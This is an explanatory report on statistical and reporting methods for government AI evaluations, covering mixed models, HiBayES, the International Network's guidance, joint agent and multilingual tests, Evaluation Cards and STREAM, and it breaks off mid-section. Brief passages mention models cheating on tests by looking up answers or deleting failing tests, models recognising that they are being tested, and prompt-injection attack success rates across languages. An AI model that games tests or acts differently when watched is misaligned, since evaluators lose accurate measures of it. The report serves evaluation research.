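log(pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)) = θᵢ − δⱼ

δⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

In the first line, AI model i answers item j correctly with probability p. The second line is CAISI's formula for GLM-5.2, rewritten in terms of the logarithm of the odds of success, where θ is again the AI model's ability and δ is the item's difficulty. CAISI (2026) had already used this formula to combine benchmarks in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The third line is the assumption that item difficulties follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread of τ.

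The third line lets an evaluator generalize because it describes items that are not in the benchmark. Statisticians call δ a random effect and θ a fixed effect, and "mixed" means the model has both. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives the usual reason for the distinction, which is that evaluators want conclusions about all the items they might have drawn but choose the AI models on purpose. The sampled items can be things other than questions. In *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), language models answered yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers, and the papers had the random effect.

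Suppose an AI model has an ability of 1.5 and the difficulties have a spread of 2. The model solves an item of average difficulty 82% of the time, an item of difficulty 1.5 half the time, and an item of difficulty 3.5 12% of the time. Its generalized accuracy, the average success rate over the whole bell curve of difficulties, is about 71.5%. This is below 82% because very easy items can raise the success rate by at most 18 points, while very hard ones can lower it by up to 82.

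Software fits the mixed model by finding the abilities and the spread of difficulties that together best explain the observed answers. Each item has the same difficulty for all 22 AI models, so every model's results help to estimate it. The regression-free method uses one AI model's results at a time and assumes nothing about how the difficulties are distributed. The mixed model's extra precision comes from its assumptions and is not justified if they are wrong.

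### Variation between items and within them

The mixed model also estimates the two parts of the variance that Miller distinguished, between items and within them. In the last example, a single answer has a variance of 0.715 × 0.285 = 0.204. Differences in success rate between items account for 0.076 of this, or 37%, and inconsistent answers to the same item account for the other 0.128.

On the logarithmic scale, the variance between items is τ², or 4, and the variance within items is always π²/3, or about 3.3. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) also uses this standard value for the variance within items. The between-item share is therefore different on this scale, at 55%. Both shares are correct, so a report that gives one must name the scale.

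NIST illustrates the split with two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies" tests whether a model can tell if an argument is logically valid. The tested models averaged about 83% on both, so a single answer has about the same total variance in each. The models answered the penguin questions more consistently, so more of the variance lay between questions. They were more likely to get the same logic question right on one attempt and wrong on another. An evaluator who wants a better estimate of generalized accuracy would therefore gain more from new questions on the penguin task, and relatively more from repeating existing questions on the logic task.

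### Item difficulty and experts' labels

GPQA Diamond's question writers labelled each question by difficulty, such as "hard undergraduate", "hard graduate" or "expert". NIST compared these labels with the difficulties that the mixed model estimated from the 22 AI models' answers. The typical difficulty was almost the same at all three levels, and the undergraduate questions varied most in difficulty. Difficulty differed more by subject, with chemistry questions harder for the models than physics or biology questions. NIST offers two possible explanations for why the labels predicted difficulty poorly: people and AI models may find different questions hard, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people.

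This is a problem for two governments that want to make their tests equally hard while keeping the items secret, because they couldn't rely on experts to match the difficulty. Abilities and difficulties have no natural zero, so an ability of 1.5 on an American test need not mean the same as 1.5 on a Chinese one. The governments could link the two scales by running some of the same AI models on both tests. As Hardy and colleagues explain for agent leaderboards, models that appear on several benchmarks connect them. If two sets of results have no models or items in common, a statistical model may still produce a comparison, but the data don't support it. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 could link the tests, because laboratories in both countries can run them without exchanging any items.

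### Assumptions and how to check them

The three lines assume that one number describes an AI model's ability on the whole benchmark, though a model may be strong in biology and weak in chemistry. They also assume that item difficulties follow a bell curve and that items are otherwise unrelated, which is doubtful when a benchmark contains the same question in many languages. An evaluator can add terms for subjects or for groups of related items, but then has more quantities to estimate.

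Some of these assumptions are easy to test. A plot of the estimated difficulties shows whether they form a bell curve or fall into clusters, and NIST's plots by subject showed that chemistry questions were harder. Very high difficulty estimates can point to faulty questions. An evaluator can also generate artificial answers from the fitted model and check whether they resemble the real ones, or compare the fitted model's accuracy estimate with the plain average. A large gap between the estimate and the average would suggest that the assumptions may not hold.

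No such check can establish that the items resemble a random sample of the wider population. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark makers draw their items at random, and "similar questions" is still loosely defined. A narrow interval for generalized accuracy on GPQA Diamond does not show how a model would perform on questions that the benchmark's writers would never have thought to include.

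The number of AI models matters too. NIST had 22, whereas school exams have thousands of candidates. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations based on six benchmarks, covering 18,000 combinations of conditions. Established fitting methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle the size, but they could give unreliable rankings and item difficulties when there were few AI models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. NIST's difficulty estimates are therefore better suited to finding questions to re-examine than to ranking questions precisely.

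Generalized accuracy also covers less than its name suggests. It extends from the items tested to similar items, with the same prompts and the same supporting software. For AI agents, this software, often called a scaffold, gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy and colleagues added terms for scaffolds and analysed more than 30,000 attempts at tasks from 22 agent benchmarks. They calculated the reliability of a ranking of AI models as

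reliability = V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × task)/T + V(model × scaffold)/S + (π²/3)/(T × S))

where each V is a variance, T is the number of tasks and S is the number of scaffolds. V(model × scaffold) measures how much some AI models benefit more than others from a particular scaffold. Extra tasks shrink every term that is divided by T, but not this one. If it equals V(model) and the evaluator uses two scaffolds, reliability can't rise above 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, however many tasks there are.

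In real data, rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99, while the reliabilities for rankings of the underlying models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. American and Chinese evaluators who used different scaffolds could rank the same models differently even if they agreed on every formula in NIST's report.

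### The British alternative

In May 2025, nine months before NIST's report, UK AISI published a related method in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The method is designed for results with several levels: repeated answers to an item, items within a benchmark, and benchmarks within a broader domain such as coding. It models each level with a bell curve centred on the value for the level above. This moves the estimate for a benchmark with few items towards the average of the others in its domain, but hardly changes the estimate for a benchmark with thousands of items.

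The method is Bayesian, so it needs a starting range of plausible values, called a prior, for each quantity. Software then draws thousands of samples from the updated distribution. Luettgau and colleagues run four separate chains of samples and check that they agree, because sampling from a complicated model can fail to converge.

In one trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The Bayesian method estimated its accuracy at 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning, and put its overall performance midway between the two. An average over all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the items were about reasoning. Which figure is more correct depends on what the evaluator means by "overall". Averaging the two domain scores would also give a midway figure, but the Bayesian method adds an interval, which in this trial spanned both domains.

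Luettgau and colleagues describe their priors as "mildly informative", but one of them is fairly strong. It implies that the two domains probably differ by only a few percentage points, when the actual gap was 37. Thousands of answers outweighed the prior here, but in a test with ten items per domain it could hide most of a real gap. They accept that choosing a prior is a matter of judgment, but argue that the choice is at least visible, so others can criticise it. A shared American and Chinese method of this kind would need agreed priors, or a rule requiring reports to state their priors and show how the results change under others.

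Their test for whether two models are equally good is a bigger problem, because it counts them as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model tested on only ten items might have an interval from about 50% to 95%, which contains another model's interval of 68% to 80%. The two would count as equivalent, although one could easily be 15 points better. An evaluator who wants to show equivalence should decide in advance how small a difference is unimportant, then check that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit.

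The method's flexibility is useful for tests of agents. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, AI models tended to pass a task on all ten attempts or fail it on all ten. A standard statistical model with one success rate for each combination of AI model, difficulty level and reasoning effort couldn't reproduce this pattern. Luettgau and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, and it scored better on a standard measure of predictive accuracy. Evaluators could compare NIST's mixed models with alternatives in the same way.

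### When simpler formulas are enough

Luettgau and colleagues suggest that conventional methods need at least 20 to 30 results in each group. The standard formula needs more than that, since Bowyer and colleagues found its intervals too narrow even with 100 items. A small test doesn't necessarily need a complicated model, however. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers mixed models hard to fit to small samples. For right-or-wrong tests of 15 to 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for one model's score and the Bonett–Price interval, an adjusted version of the paired formula, for the difference between two models. In simulations, the Bonett–Price interval was more dependable in the worst cases than the Bayesian paired method that Bowyer and colleagues favoured. Below 15 items, Arawjo's software reports no statistics.

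These recommendations conflict less than they seem to. A hierarchical model improves estimates from a small test by using data from related tests, which a single 30-item benchmark doesn't have. The Wilson formula is enough for one AI model's score, and the paired formula is enough for comparing two AI models on the same set of unrelated items, once repeated answers to each item have been averaged. Mixed and hierarchical models are worth the extra work when many AI models take the same test, results come from several benchmarks of very different sizes, or the evaluator wants to know which items are hard. Even then, a report can print the simpler interval beside the modelled one so that readers can see how much of the precision comes from the statistical model's assumptions.

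### What NIST disclosed

NIST AI 800-3 discloses a method, its results on three public benchmarks, and some facts about the questions in them. It contains no test of a national-security danger. UK AISI was similarly careful. Its summary of the British method, *HiBayES*, reports results only from public benchmarks, and the institute also released the software. A Chinese evaluator could apply either method to its own private items without asking either government for anything. The output would be more sensitive than the method, because a mixed model fitted to a secret cyber benchmark estimates the difficulty of every item in it.

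## Common testing practices among government evaluators

Evaluators who agree on formulas can still prompt, run and grade a test differently. Government evaluators ran into this problem in November 2024, when they first tested a model together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the trial, which tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the trial covered general knowledge, multilingual ability and the tendency to invent facts not found in a given text. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, included the lesson that small differences in method can have a large effect on the results.

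### How the Network came to agree

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting that month in San Francisco. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. When the Network later tested models in Mandarin Chinese, Australia analyzed the Chinese-language results.

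The members met again in San Diego in December 2025. They gave the Network its current name and made Britain its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members agreed on eight points, which they published in February 2026. One is that evaluations should be transparent and "in principle, repeatable". UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that a report should allow others to replicate the results and the analysis. The members also agreed that uncertainty estimates are critical. They did not agree on which information evaluators should share, or on how flexible a report template should be.

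The United States also has a political reason for its membership. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), one of CAISI's aims in the Network is to "counter authoritarian influence". Chinese membership is therefore unlikely for now, but Chinese laboratories can read and use whatever the Network publishes.

### The July 2026 guidance

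The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first joint guidance, *Best Practice*, in July 2026. The guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a program or another AI model can grade, and it follows the order in which an evaluator works.

The evaluator begins by writing down what the test is for, defining the skill to be measured, and explaining why a benchmark measures that skill. The evaluator then surveys public benchmarks and reads some of their items. A benchmark can't be used to compare the leading models if they all score near the maximum. The evaluator also checks whether the benchmark has enough items to detect the differences that matter and whether models may have trained on those items. A human score on the same items helps readers judge whether a score of 10%, say, is strong or weak.

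In designing the test, the Network separates how a model produces answers from how the evaluator grades them. Evaluators should always grade every model the same way, but they can vary prompts and settings, because a prompt that works for one model may work badly for another and make it seem less capable than it is. How far to standardise prompts and settings depends on whether the evaluator wants to compare models under identical conditions or find each one's best performance.

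If an evaluator tries twenty prompts on a benchmark and reports the highest score, that score is partly due to luck. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and advises splitting the benchmark into three separate parts. The evaluator explores with two to five items, tunes prompts and settings on 70–80% of the items, and calculates the reported score from the remaining 20–30%.

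This protection makes the final score less precise, which is a serious problem on a small benchmark. If the evaluator in the earlier example kept only 50 of the 200 items for the final score, Model A's standard error would double from 2.8 to 5.7 points. The Network says that the percentages are only a starting point and that very large benchmarks need a smaller share for tuning. On a small benchmark, the evaluator must choose between a score that may be too high and one that is very imprecise.

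During the test, evaluators should start with small runs to catch bugs and keep complete logs of what the model and any AI grader received and produced. They should also record:

- the version of the model and of the test code
- the company that served the model, and any compression it used
- the temperature and related settings, and how much reasoning the model was allowed
- whether safeguards were on
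- the number of attempts at each item, and how these were combined into a score

Transcripts can show that a model cheated, for example by looking up answers online or deleting a failing software test. They may also show that it recognised it was being tested. The Network advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, because a faulty installation can lower a model's performance without any obvious sign.

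Under the guidance's single sentence on error bars, evaluators should report uncertainty in an appropriate form, which can be standard errors, confidence intervals or the Bayesian equivalent. Two members could therefore follow the guidance exactly and report error bars of very different widths.

### Sensitive or unsettled?

The guidance does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results. It also excludes red-team testing (deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards), tests of AI agents, assessments that need specialists, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, studies of how much AI helps people, and open-ended real-world trials.

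Secrecy does not explain most of these omissions. The Network says that much of its advice still applies to agents but that the supporting software and test environment raise further problems, and it refers readers to public guidance by NIST and others. After the July meeting in Seoul, the AI Security Institute reported that agents would get particular attention in the next round of guidance. Members had already tested agents together and published the results. For tests of whether AI helps people, the Network cites public advice from the research organisation RAND, and NIST published its own draft four months later.

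Red-team testing is harder to classify because some of its results are dangerous to publish. Canada's AI Safety Institute addressed this in a post for the Network, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED, Canada's industry department). The post recommends that evaluators publish as much as possible but withhold dangerous test content, successful techniques for attacking a model, and a large share of any test items that developers might train on. Evaluators would still describe how they built and checked a secret dataset, perhaps with artificial examples.

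All three exceptions concern the contents and findings of particular tests. The post lists statistical methods, settings and grading procedures as things to disclose, except where details of a procedure would help an attacker. It distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as the Network's members, and developers. Chinese evaluators would presumably get the public version, which would still include most of the method.

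### NIST's draft and the reliability of agents

The Network based its guidance on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI released on January 30, 2026 and kept open for comment until March 31. The Network was still citing it as an initial draft in July. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's guidance largely covers the first two.

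Researchers at Princeton University submitted *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) to NIST. They quote the draft's warning that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format or conditions in the test environment, though both can change the results. They also support its suggestions that evaluators consider publishing item-level results and transcripts. Their main objection is that a single accuracy figure does not show how unreliable an AI agent is from one run to the next.

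Suppose one agent always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks, while another has a 70% chance on every task. Both average 70%. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first solves its 70 tasks every time. The second solves about 17 tasks on all five attempts but solves nearly all 100 at least once.

The figure that matters depends on how the agent is used. A company that wants an agent to process refunds needs it to succeed every time, so the second agent is much worse. An attacker who can keep retrying a break-in needs only one success, so the second agent is much more dangerous for that use. Evaluators often report the chance of at least one success in k attempts, written pass@k. A single-attempt success rate of 70% for one model is not comparable to a pass@5 of 70% for another.

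The Princeton researchers ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more than 500 times, with five runs per task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the models' accuracy rose steadily, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers' reliability measure combines giving the same result each time, handling reworded instructions and small faults, and predicting when a task is likely to go wrong. The researchers call the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks, and the models are now at least a year old.

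They also found that mistakes in a benchmark can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. Some answer keys in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, were wrong, so an agent that solved one of those tasks and was confident in its answer looked overconfident. When the researchers removed the known errors, nearly all the agents appeared better at predicting their own success.

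NIST's draft treats the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision, but the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. Their position seems right for agents, since a single run can't distinguish the two agents in the example.

### What changed the scores in joint tests

Governments have divided the work in joint tests in different ways. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before the model's release, they had tested its biological, cyber and software skills and its safeguards. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes the British institute's description of the tests as "separate but complementary". Dividing the work this way lets the institutes test more, but it can't show whether the two teams would have got the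 same score on the same test.

The Network's next two exercises focused on method, and neither report lists the United States as a participant. The first, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026), tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests. Some prompts were about crime, privacy and copyright, and others tried to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. An AI model graded the responses, and people in the participating institutes then graded them again.

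The second exercise, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents. One part dealt with fraud and leaks of private information. In the other, British, European Union and Australian teams gave two open models, E and F, hacking puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden string of text. The teams used 79 puzzles from the Intercode benchmark and 40 much harder ones from Cybench. For Cybench, they used software that CAISI had published. Each agent normally had ten attempts at every puzzle. The teams then changed one setting at a time.

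The table shows how far some of these changes moved the results in the two exercises.

| What changed | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: extra instructions to reason | Intercode | Model E fell from 67.5% to 62.0%, and Model F from 56.5% to 55.6% |
| Prompt: step-by-step reasoning with a worked example | Intercode | Model E fell from 67.5% to 62.8%, and Model F from 56.5% to 50.8% |
| Temperature: 0.55 to 1.15 | Intercode | Model E's average score fell by about 39% |
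| Token limit: 2.5 million to 5 million | Intercode and Cybench | Almost no additional successes |
| Language: English to Japanese | Prompt injection (hidden or conflicting instructions) | Attacks succeeded 63.7% of the time instead of 26.3% on one model, and 33% instead of 23% on the other |
| Grader: human to AI model | 400 Japanese responses per model | Share judged acceptable rose from 79.8% to 89.8% for one model, and from 92.5% to 97.3% for the other |

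Seah and colleagues applied UK AISI's hierarchical statistical method to all the hacking results and found no significant effect from changing the prompt, but there were too few puzzles to show that the effect is negligible. Model E led Model F by 11 points with the original prompt, 6.4 points with the extra reasoning instructions, and 12 points with the worked example. Two laboratories using different prompts could therefore agree that Model E was better but report leads that differ by a factor of nearly two.

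**Temperature.** Raising the temperature made Model E try more varied approaches but solve fewer puzzles, while Model F hardly changed, probably because it also had two other settings, top_p and top_k, that stopped it from choosing very improbable words. The same temperature therefore did not produce the same randomness in both models, so a report that gives only the temperature is incomplete. In a test by South Korea on fraud and leaks, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 made no significant difference to another model.

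The report on the exercise attributes the drop at high temperatures to Model E in its detailed analysis but to Model F in its list of key findings. A reader with the item-level results could quickly check which is correct.

A token is a short piece of text, and a limit on tokens caps how long an agent can work. Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the limit barely helped because the agent was mostly repeating itself. Much lower limits would have reduced scores. Model F needed 125,000 tokens to pass 50% on Intercode, and on Cybench the two models had barely reached 5% by 150,000. Seah and colleagues caution that more capable models might make better use of a larger budget, so evaluators should find the point of diminishing returns for each new generation.

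**Faults in the test.** The instructions for one Intercode puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both agents failed another puzzle all ten times. In the case the team examined, the test machine could not reach a website from which the agent had to download a file, though the file opened normally in a browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A more capable agent might have worked around them, so some of the failures reflect both the agent and the environment.

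Safeguards were generally only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but the Japanese results show that the gap can be large for a particular kind of attack. Translation can also change the meaning of a test item. In one prompt about copying someone's handwriting, the English word was "forge" and the Malay word meant "copy". Differences in law can make a test wrong in some countries. The Canadian team pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a test that treats reproducing it as a violation gives the wrong answer there. American and Chinese evaluators would find many more differences in what counts as an acceptable response.

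**Graders.** The AI grader in the language exercise disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. It often misjudged responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. The disagreement rate was higher in tests of agents, at 15–36% for one AI grader and 23–41% for another, depending on the language. Both graders were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the human graders.

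Even with every setting fixed, the agents' results varied between attempts. Model F had a mix of successes and failures on 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, and Model E did on 39. Under one prompt, Model F's Intercode score had a standard deviation of 5.5 points across attempts. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which supports the Princeton researchers' choice of five runs.

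Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all of this variation. The Network points out that answers can still differ because of how a provider groups requests from different users. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a machine that kept only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round that to 1,010. Both the size of a group of requests and the type of chip can affect the order of addition. The differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and everything it writes afterwards may then be different.

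Australia and Japan reran some of the language tests on their own systems to look for such effects. The exercise's main findings don't quantify the effect, and its headline results come from a single run per language. Singapore and South Korea later used a more revealing design to test agents. They agreed on the main features of the agent software and on the scoring criteria, then built separate test environments to see whether the environment affected the findings. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* explains that they also wanted the tasks to be closer to real use.

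### Why the usual error bar misses these differences

Evaluators usually calculate an error bar from the differences between items within one test. A prompt or a lenient grader affects the whole test, so it moves the average up or down but has almost no effect on the error bar.

The 400 Japanese responses from the first model in the table show how misleading this can be. The human grades give a 95% interval of 75.8% to 83.7%, and the AI grades give 86.8% to 92.7%. The intervals don't overlap, even though they are for the same responses. The AI grader's errors also didn't cancel out when comparing the two models. The second model led by 12.8 points in the human grades but only 7.5 in the AI grades.

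Canada's guidance has the same limitation. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson formula. ISED defines the interval as the range of scores to expect with a different set of similar questions, so it does not account for changes in the prompt, server or grader.

An evaluator can include such differences by adding a term to Miller's formula:

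Var(score) = V(items)/n + V(answers)/(n × K) + V(setup)/S

As before, n is the number of items and K is the number of answers to each item. In the new term, S is the number of setups, such as different prompts, and V(setup) measures how much the model's average score differs from one reasonable setup to another. Most tests use a single setup, so S is 1 and the new term stays the same size however many items the evaluator adds.

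Suppose that changing the prompt typically moves Model A's score by 3 points. With 200 items and one prompt, the full standard error is √(2.8² + 3²), or 4.1 points instead of 2.8. Using 2,000 items would reduce it only to 3.1. Splitting the original 200 items evenly among four prompts would reduce it to 3.2 without requiring any more answers. But four prompts give only a rough estimate of V(setup), and the calculation assumes that each prompt affects all items similarly.

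An evaluator can fix or vary each setting. An evaluator who fixes the prompt must print it in the report and limit the claim to that prompt, just as benchmark accuracy, in NIST's terms, applies only to the items in the benchmark. To make a claim about the model more generally, the evaluator has to try several reasonable prompts and include the differences in score in the error bar. The same choice applies to the temperature, tools, token limit and agent software. Fixing every setting makes it easier for a second team to reproduce the score, but two teams that use the same unsuitable prompt will both underestimate the model.

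Hardware is hard to keep constant between tests, since a second laboratory may not have the same chips and an online provider may change its systems without notice. An evaluator can at least repeat part of the test on a second system and report any difference in the results.

Grading errors need a different treatment because averaging over more responses does not remove a consistent bias. The Network recommends checking AI grades against human grades on a representative sample, and mentions prediction-powered inference. In the simplest form of this method, the evaluator adds the average difference between human and AI grades in the sample (human minus AI) to the AI grader's average over all responses. If the AI grader passed 90% of all responses, and people found that it had wrongly passed ten of 100 randomly chosen responses, the corrected score would be 80%. The correction has a standard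 error of about 3 percentage points, which the error bar should include.

This technique would also make it easier for two countries to choose a common AI grader. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight grader, so a company cannot change or withdraw that copy as it could a grader offered online. In the agent exercise, however, the open-weight grader disagreed with people more often. Laboratories could still use such a grader by correcting for its average error with a human-checked sample, though a less accurate grader needs a larger sample to reach the same precision.

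## Report forms and the US report on DeepSeek V4 Pro

Evaluators also have to tell readers which prompts, grader and error bar they chose. The reporting standard Evaluation Cards, from June 2026, is software that fills in a form from public results, while STREAM, from 2025, is a checklist that evaluators complete themselves.

### Evaluation Cards

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built their form mainly from other researchers' advice. They screened 748 papers on evaluation practice, kept 52, and extracted 730 recommendations, which they sorted by stage: design, preparation, running the test, later upkeep, and publication. They also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff about what they need to know before relying on a score.

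The working version has 28 fields. Software fills nearly all of them by merging descriptions of benchmarks, a community database of test results, and catalogues of AI models. It stores each score with a path that runs from a family of benchmarks down to a single subset and scoring rule. In one example, the figure in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is the model's accuracy on the advanced problems of a benchmark called MATH-500, as listed by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anyone who compared that figure with another model's score on all of MATH would be comparing results from two different tests.

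Each card shows whether an outsider could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources agree. For an ordinary benchmark, the rerun check requires only the temperature and the limit on output length. For an AI agent, it also requires the agent software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent's work, but not the hardware.

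Even so, Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one required setting. The collection covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (the body of the paper gives 101,955). The temperature was missing from 94% of the combinations, and no result for an agent came with a plan or limits. Documentation for the median benchmark was 10.7% complete. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to check it against. Scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same measure.

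Some of these figures may overstate the problem. On 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied 16.6%. But the figures describe a database, and a temperature that a developer published in a PDF presumably counts as missing if nobody copied it into the database. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. Model A from the earlier example always solves 120 of its 200 items and solves the other 80 half the time. If an evaluator ran it twice, with one answer per item, the two scores would differ by more than five points about one time in ten. Some of the 94 disagreements could therefore be due to chance.

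The code is open, so a Chinese institute could run its own copy and use the same fields without joining anything.

### STREAM and details too dangerous to print

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They revised the criteria after comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. A report scores 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. For uncertainty, it gets half a point if it gives a standard error, or a confidence interval with its confidence level, and a full point if it also gives the number of runs.

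All the information has to be in one document, because readers miss details that are scattered across several. The score covers only the reporting, so a bad test that its makers describe honestly can earn full marks. Outsiders can use the checklist too. Reed (2025) and two co-authors applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

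A report could earn the full point on STREAM's uncertainty criterion without saying whether its interval covers only variation between runs on the same questions or also the choice of questions. STREAM's own sample answer leaves this unclear. It describes an invented model that averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. The sample answer for a neighbouring criterion gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Dividing 8.2 by √10 gives a standard error of 2.6, and two standard errors on either side of the average produce the printed interval almost exactly. The interval therefore seems to cover only variation between runs, which is what NIST calls benchmark accuracy.

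STREAM offers two ways to handle dangerous details. Evaluators may black out most of a sample question if readers can still judge how hard it is. The specimen hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but keeps the approximate length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty rank, the 54th percentile. Evaluators may also omit a detail from the public report without lowering its score if they give the detail to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and print that body's statement about it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest this second option for techniques that defeat a model's safeguards.

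The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would publish less. The public tier in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* includes the method of analysis, the main findings, results on public benchmarks and the study's limitations. In-depth evaluation methods go only to trusted networks, and private datasets stay private. STREAM, by contrast, calls for a detailed public account of elicitation, except for sensitive details. STREAM's second device also needs a body that readers trust. Chinese readers may not accept an American institute's word about an American model, and American readers may have the same doubt about a Chinese institute and a Chinese model.

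### Nine fields

Although STREAM was written for chemical and biological tests, most of its criteria would suit any subject. The rerun check in Evaluation Cards is much shorter but has nothing about error bars. A general report on an AI test could manage with nine fields, most of them taken from these two standards:

1. Model version, including the reasoning setting, any compression and the active safeguards.
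2. Items and their source: which benchmark and subset, who wrote it, and whether it is public.
3. The number of items, and of runs on each.
4. Elicitation: prompts, tools, agent software and token budget.
5. The grader, and for an AI grader, how often it agrees with people.
6. The estimate, with the rule for calculating it.
7. The interval and its method: confidence level, formula, and which kinds of variation it covers.
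8. Exclusions: items, runs or models left out, and why.
9. Known faults, such as wrong answer keys, cheating, or items that have leaked into training data.

This is a working list that no government has adopted. ISED would also have evaluators state what the test is meant to inform.

The token budget has become more important since the Network's joint tests, where doubling it barely helped. UK AISI and the company Irregular found that since November 2025 the leading models have been able to productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger on cyber tasks.

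How the interval is calculated matters just as much, as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows. The model scored 21.4 ± 0.9 on ExploitBench, which has 41 software flaws and 16 possible achievements, or flags, for each. The ± 0.9 fits the ordinary formula for 1,968 independent items, which is what three runs of 41 × 16 flags would give, and the error bars of the three other models in that row fit it too. But the flags for one flaw are closely related, since a model that cannot make the program crash is unlikely to take control of it. A standard error clustered by flaw could be several times larger. CAISI doesn't print its formula, so readers have to infer it from the published figures.

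### What CAISI found about DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its report on May 1. It used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested, roughly level with GPT-5 and about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek reported that V4 was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. V4 was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

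CAISI compared overall ability using the same item response model it later used for GLM-5.2, weighting each domain equally and each benchmark equally within its domain. V4 scored 800 ± 28, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46 (95% intervals). With its lead, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. V4's lead over GPT-5.4 mini is 51 ± 54 if the two errors are independent, so "similar" is a fair description of those two models.

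The eight-month figure has no uncertainty interval, but a rough one can be calculated. V4 performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old, while Opus 4.6, which was two months old, scored 999. Scores therefore rose about 200 points in six months, or 33 a month, so V4's margin of ± 28 points corresponds to slightly less than a month either way. This estimate includes only the uncertainty in V4's own score and treats the set of benchmarks as fixed.

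The nine benchmark scores had no intervals either. CAISI reprinted most of them with standard errors in July, which makes it possible to calculate how far V4 trailed GPT-5.5 on each:

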